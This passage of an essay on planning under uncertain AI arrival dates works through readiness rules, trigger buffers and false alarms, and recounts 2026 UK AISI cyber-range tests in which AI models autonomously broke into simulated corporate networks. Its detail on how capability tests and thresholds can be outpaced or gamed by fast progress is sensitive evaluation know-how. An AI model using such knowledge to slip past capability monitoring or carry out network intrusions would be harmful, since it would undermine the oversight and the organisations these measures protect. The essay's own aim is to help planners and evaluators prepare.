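A chance of "never" moves the first rule's date later, by an amount that depends on how the costs of lateness and idleness compare. Suppose the team raises the chance of "later or never" from 10% to 40% and scales down its other probabilities in proportion. If lateness costs nine times as much as idleness, the ready date moves only from month 5 to month 5.3. If the costs are equal, it moves from month 8 to month 12. Once the chance of "never" passes 50%, a team with equal costs should not prepare in advance,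 because the chance of a release by any given date stays below 50%.

Under the second rule, the team also needs a date to stop staying ready, because if the release might never come, its hazard eventually falls as months pass without it. The earlier example assumed a 20% chance that the release never comes and otherwise a constant hazard of 20% a month. In that case, the chance of a release in the next month drops from 16% to 5% after about 11 months without one. If K is 20 times a, the team should have the reviewers ready from the start and stop keeping them ready after 11 months.

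The first rule also needs a stand-down date, because otherwise a team could keep paying to stay ready for an event that never comes. If the release comes after the team stands down, the team will be three months late, at a cost of 3b, which can serve as K. If b is nine times a, K is 27a, and the team should stay ready until the hazard falls below about 4% a month. In the team's forecast, the hazard is still around 14% at month 18, well above that threshold.

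### Waiting for information

So far the team has chosen its date using only what it knows at month 0. It might do better to wait to decide until it knows more.

Suppose the team can sign a non-refundable $600,000 contract with its reviewers. If the reviewers aren't ready when the model is released, the harm will be $2 million. Next month the laboratory will publish test results, and there is a 60% chance that it will drop the model because the results are so poor. If the team waits, it therefore has a 60% chance of saving $600,000, or $360,000 on average. But signing a month later raises the chance that the reviewers won't be ready in time. If it raises that chance by 5 percentage points, the expected loss is $100,000 and waiting is worth $260,000. If it raises it by 20 points, the expected loss is $400,000 and the team should sign now. The expected saving and the expected loss are equal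 at 18 points.

News is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision and will arrive before the decision has to be made. If the team would sign the contract whether the results are good or bad, it gains nothing by waiting for them.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world probably won't go away until the transformation is happening, by which time only crude responses will be possible. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date from the plausible range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

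A team can often get some of the benefit of waiting without the risk by splitting the preparation. The review team spends its first month writing a test plan and asking reviewers whether they would be available. This work costs little, requires no signed contracts, and can be reused for another model. If the team does it immediately, the remaining lead time is two months, so the expensive part can start in month 3 instead of month 2, which gives the team an extra month to learn more before starting it.

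Governments can split their preparation in the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, suggests that governments should wait for visible effects on jobs and wages before they adjust their labour policies. But expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that wants to respond to job losses within months has to build these systems before the losses appear.

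### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Research groups and funders can't choose one date to be ready by, because different kinds of work become useful at different times. Work that would help if AI arrives in 2028 may be useless if it arrives in 2045.

Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, took up this question in 2014 for work on risks to humanity's survival. His reason for working later is *nearsightedness*: people see distant problems poorly and may spend years on the wrong one. He thought it plausible that specific research done then could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. There are several reasons to do other kinds of work early:

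- Changing direction helps more the sooner it happens.
- Skills and better organisation keep paying off for longer.
- Early recruitment brings in people who recruit others, so that one hour might produce a hundred later hours.
- Some research has to happen in sequence, as a builder can't start the tenth floor before the ninth.

Ord concluded that the community should spend the next decade mainly choosing its direction and growing, and do most of the research on specific risks afterward.

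That advice assumed a long wait. Ord cited a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, then 26 years away. In *Broad Timelines*, his own median for transformative AI is 2038. The milestones differ somewhat, but the date is almost the same and the wait is now less than half as long. By Ord's argument, much more of the effort should now go into direct work.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) takes uncertainty about the date into account. If AI comes early, few people will have had time to work on its safety, so each extra person makes a bigger difference. Cotton-Barratt assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred, so each doubling of effort adds roughly the same chance of success. If a doubling adds 5 percentage points, the 11th researcher adds 0.69 points and the 101st adds 0.07.

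The value of an extra unit of work on early arrival (within 20 years of 2015), divided by its value for later arrival (20 to 70 years), is the product of three ratios:

The value of extra work on the early scenario, relative to the late one, can be estimated as (probability of early ÷ probability of late) × (relevance of work done now to early ÷ to late) × (total effort on late ÷ total effort on early).

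Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 multiply to 3.3, so work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as work on late arrival, although the colleagues thought early arrival less than a quarter as likely. A second model, which assumed that work today attracts more work later, gave 0.66, so work on late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival.

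These results are fragile, as Cotton-Barratt says. Combining the lowest estimates for all three ratios gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. The models are more useful for showing that early arrival shouldn't be dismissed just because it is unlikely than for setting a budget.

Suppose 100 researchers must split between preparing for AI to arrive early, which has a 25% chance, and preparing for it to arrive late, which has a 75% chance. If both kinds of work have the same diminishing returns and no one else joins, 25 researchers should prepare for early arrival. But if AI comes late, more people will join in the meantime. If 100 will join, 50 of today's researchers should prepare for early arrival. If 300 will join, all 100 should, because the newcomers will make up the 75% of all 400 researchers who should prepare for late arrival. This assumes that the two kinds of work don't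 help each other.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. A later date gives people more time to increase their resources and understand the problem. The note estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035.

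Forethought also estimates that, if humanity avoided losing control to AI, the future would be 30–50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes an extreme concentration of power less likely. On the higher figure, someone who could lower the risk of losing control by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would need to lower it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good, before considering which date is likelier. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers may well be able to do this and should concentrate on early dates. Funders often can't, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in two years. Work on making the future better in other ways may matter most if automation takes more than ten years.

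Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, argued that most people should still focus on early arrival. He gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also thought that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, more often than the other way around. Ord is more worried than Greenblatt about late arrival, because by 2035 the leading companies, technology and political order may have changed, and people who kept warning of 2027 may have lost their credibility.

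The decision therefore depends largely on how useful a particular project would remain if the event came later than expected. A method for testing whether a model can break into networks will probably be useful for years, with new tasks, but a plan that depends on who runs one American agency won't be.

Slow projects can still be worth starting. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that transformative AI has about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving sooner. The risk of being too late therefore removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after taking AI timelines into account.

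### Acting on a date or on a condition

A plan can start on a calendar date or when somebody observes a condition. A date is easy to put into a budget, and nobody can dispute whether it has arrived, but it doesn't change when the forecast does. Waiting for a condition ties the start to actual events, but this helps only if the condition gives enough warning.

Suppose the laboratory always finishes training two months before a release and announces it the same day. If the review team waited for that announcement to begin its three months of preparation, it would always be one month late. That is as bad as nine idle months if a month of lateness is nine times as bad as an idle month. The calendar plan, which has the team ready by month 5, is as bad as about eight idle months on average if the last 10% of releases come around month 30, so the two plans are nearly equal.

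But if the team does the cheap first month of work in advance, its lead time falls to two months and the signal comes just in time. That early work is then the only expense of waiting for the condition, while the calendar plan still leaves reviewers idle for months. A one-month difference in lead time can therefore determine whether a condition works better than a date.

The team can also combine a fixed date with a condition by starting in month 4 or when training ends, whichever comes first. It will then start by month 4 even if the laboratory doesn't disclose when training ends, and it can start sooner if training ends early and the release is likely to follow early too.

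Sarma and colleagues would tie different types of policy to different conditions. Security measures should respond to what AI has been shown to be capable of, because a model that helps design dangerous pathogens is dangerous before anyone sells it. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is expensive. Economic measures can follow observed effects.

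### How large the buffer has to be

A trigger has to go off before the danger has fully developed. The necessary lead time depends on how fast the capability grows, how often someone measures it and how long the response takes.

Suppose a capability doubles every four months, testers measure it every three months, and the response takes five. In the worst case, the model passes the trigger level the day after a test. Three months go by before the next test, and then five more before the response is ready. In those eight months the capability doubles twice. The trigger must therefore fire at a quarter of the critical level. In general,

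trigger level = critical level × 2^−((testing interval + response time)/doubling time).

If the critical level is a time horizon of eight hours, the trigger should be set at two hours. Monthly testing would raise the trigger to 2.8 hours, so more frequent testing lets the testers wait for stronger evidence. The response time must include any time spent analysing results or getting approval.

The doubling time is the least certain of these numbers, and estimates of it can quickly become outdated. The UK's AI Security Institute measures the length of hacking tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Its May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports that the institute's estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026.

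A ministry that had set its buffer in November, with the same three-month tests and five-month response, would have chosen a buffer of one doubling and put the trigger at half the critical level. At the newer rate, the capability would go from the trigger to the critical level in 4.7 months, and the response could be more than three months late. The trigger should have been at 31% of the critical level. Even that might have been too high, because two models released after February, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend implied.

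The measure was also near its limit. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI capped the models at 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task, and without that cap success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. A trigger set at a 20-hour horizon could never fire reliably on these tasks, however capable the models became.

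### False alarms, missed signals and expiry dates

Tests are noisy, so a trigger will sometimes fire too early and sometimes fail to fire. How much evidence a team should require depends on the losses from responding and from not responding. If responding causes a loss of c but prevents a loss of K when the capability is present, the team should respond once the probability that the capability is present exceeds c/K.

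Suppose a capability has a 5% chance of being present, and a test detects it 90% of the time when it is present but raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it is absent. After one alarm, the chance that the capability is present is 32%. After a second alarm from an independent test, it is 81%. If the response costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent, the team should act on the first alarm, even though about two out of three first alarms are false. If the response costs half the loss, the team should test again before acting.

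Acting on the first alarm can wear people out, even if it is the right decision every time. In Cotton-Barratt's version of this problem, when an event with a 1% chance doesn't happen, it usually looks in hindsight as if it never could have, and few people want to spend 20 years on work that will probably look wasted. A team can reduce the damage by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. The first alarm might lead to a new test within two weeks and a call to the reviewers, and the second to the full response.

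The team needs a larger buffer if its tests can miss a signal. With a test that misses one real case in ten, the team will sometimes not detect the signal until the next round. To allow for one missed signal in the earlier example, the team has to plan for 11 months instead of 8 and set the trigger at 15% of the critical level instead of 25%.

Testing only new releases can also miss a signal. In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview completed one simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10, and also completed a second attack that no model had completed before.

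A trigger should have a review date, on which someone checks whether the doubling time, the response time and the test are still right. With a four-month doubling time, a yearly review would come after three doublings, by which time the whole buffer could be gone. The trigger should also have an expiry date, after which nobody may rely on it without renewing it. In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in effect set an expiry date for cyber-risk analyses when it advised organisations to treat any from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

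### Flood forecasts and AI safety frameworks

Humanitarian agencies already use triggers of this kind for floods, storms and droughts. In forecast-based aid, an agency and its donors agree before the season on a forecast threshold, a sum of money and how it will be spent. If the forecast passes the threshold, the agency can spend the money without a new appeal. In some schemes, an early, uncertain forecast starts cheap preparations, such as checking lists of recipients, and a later, more reliable one releases the main payment. Agencies accept that they will sometimes pay for aid before a flood that doesn't come, and can limit the waste by choosing help that poor households can use anyway, such as cash.

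AI developers have copied parts of this design, but they lack the historical record it depends on. An agency can use decades of river measurements to estimate how often a threshold would have given a false alarm, and donors see enough floods to judge the scheme by its average results. There is no similar record of how often AI models that reached a given score went on to cause a disaster.

OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical", for each type of risk. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for biological and chemical risks. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that is at High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. High can serve as the first stage of a warning only if a model line takes longer to get from High to Critical than the company needs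 to build the next set of safeguards. To find out whether it does, the company would have to compare the two times, as in the buffer formula.

Unlike a flood agency, a developer can also delay the event it is preparing for by slowing its own work. When OpenAI found evidence of Critical hacking abilities in August, it slowed development until it had the right safeguards. A company that will really pause needs a smaller buffer. But its pause doesn't stop its rivals, and a hospital or a bank can't pause development at all, so outsiders need a larger buffer than the developer for the same capability.

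OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though the model had reached the Critical threshold, with what the company describes as its strongest safeguards yet. A forecaster who expects a threshold to delay a release should check whether reaching it requires a halt or only more safeguards.

### The UK's cyber ranges, April to December 2026

AISI's *cyber ranges* are simulated computer networks that AI models try to break into. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had finished the one called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thought would take human experts about 20 hours.

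| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview finishes The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | AISI reports that a newer version finishes it in 6 of 10, and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 |
| September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra |
| 1 December | AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have solved "Zero Energy", its hardest range |

The April figures come from The Decoder, which also reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. If the condition was that a model can do this at all, a single success would have met it, even though three successes in ten attempts are poor evidence about a model's exact success rate. A condition that required success in most attempts would have been met a month later.

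Both early ranges were small networks without defenders. Engadget reports that AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a protected network with no deliberate way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had raised its forecasts of hacking ability throughout the year, but progress was still faster than it forecast, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

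The result doesn't prove that AI can break into any company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching, one important Windows protection was off, and an error in the router settings gave the models a better starting position than intended. The range also left out the cloud services that most organisations rely on. But AISI thinks bigger budgets or a human helper could improve the results. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, down from $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

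The dates of these events matter to a company that has to strengthen its own network because they affect how long it has to respond. If the work takes five months, a company that started when Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April would have been ready in September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. One that waited for the Zero Energy result on 1 December will be ready in May 2027.

GPT-6 Astra has safeguards against misuse, so the more important date may be when criminals can download something comparable. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Counting four to seven months from September gives January to April 2027. The first company would have a margin of at least four months, and the second would be one to four months late. AISI warns that this gap doesn't predict whether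 open models will match the most recent jumps, so the actual date could be later.

The hardest range was therefore a good test of the models, but a company that waited for a model to pass it before acting would have had no buffer left. The easier range in April lacked many features of a real network, but it gave a more useful warning because it came sooner.

### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments stop asking when AGI will arrive and prepare for a range of dates. They compare this to how defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible, would have huge consequences and needs a lot of preparation.

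One framework separates two kinds of policy. Some are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as government experts who understand the technology, the ability to test models, systems for tracking progress and forums for international coordination. Others make sense only for some arrival dates. For example, the case for strict safety requirements in the near future depends on AI coming soon, and the case for a wait-and-see policy on jobs depends on it coming later. For policies of this second kind, a government should write down its assumption about timing and decide in advance what evidence would make it reconsider.

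The study suggests two such signs: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. METR reported a similar but not identical measure to the second, finding that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. A government that adopted the second sign as a trigger should probably decide what it would do before the share reaches 50%.

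*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, another RAND paper (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), similarly recommends that the United States prioritize avoiding disaster on any path to AGI and keep as many long-term options open as possible. It recommends this instead of trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

Preparing for early dates can do harm that is easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues note that badly designed rules can favour large companies, discourage open-source work and prevent research whose absence nobody will notice. They also object that a possible catastrophe can be used to justify almost any precaution. The second readiness rule has this flaw because a/K approaches zero as K grows, so the rule requires permanent readiness for everything. A planner can limit the problem by including in K only the part of the loss that the preparation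 would prevent. If a measure would avert 1% of a catastrophe, K is 1% of the loss, and the planner has to compare the measure with others that might avert more.

Sarma and colleagues are also sceptical of "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and a series of benchmarks that were supposed to be durable, none of which led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people argue about what they mean once a model passes them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. The researchers would use indicators to prompt a reassessment rather than to commit a government to a particular action.

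That is sensible when there is time to reassess. Their table of indicators from early 2026 describes AI as having limited ability to carry out complex security-related operations by itself, but by December two models had solved Zero Energy. A three-month debate uses up as much of the buffer as a missed test, which in the earlier example lowers the necessary trigger from 25% to 15% of the critical level. A government that wants to keep its freedom to decide has to start deciding sooner. It can also commit in advance to the cheap, reversible steps, such as more frequent testing and early access for defenders, and debate only the expensive ones.
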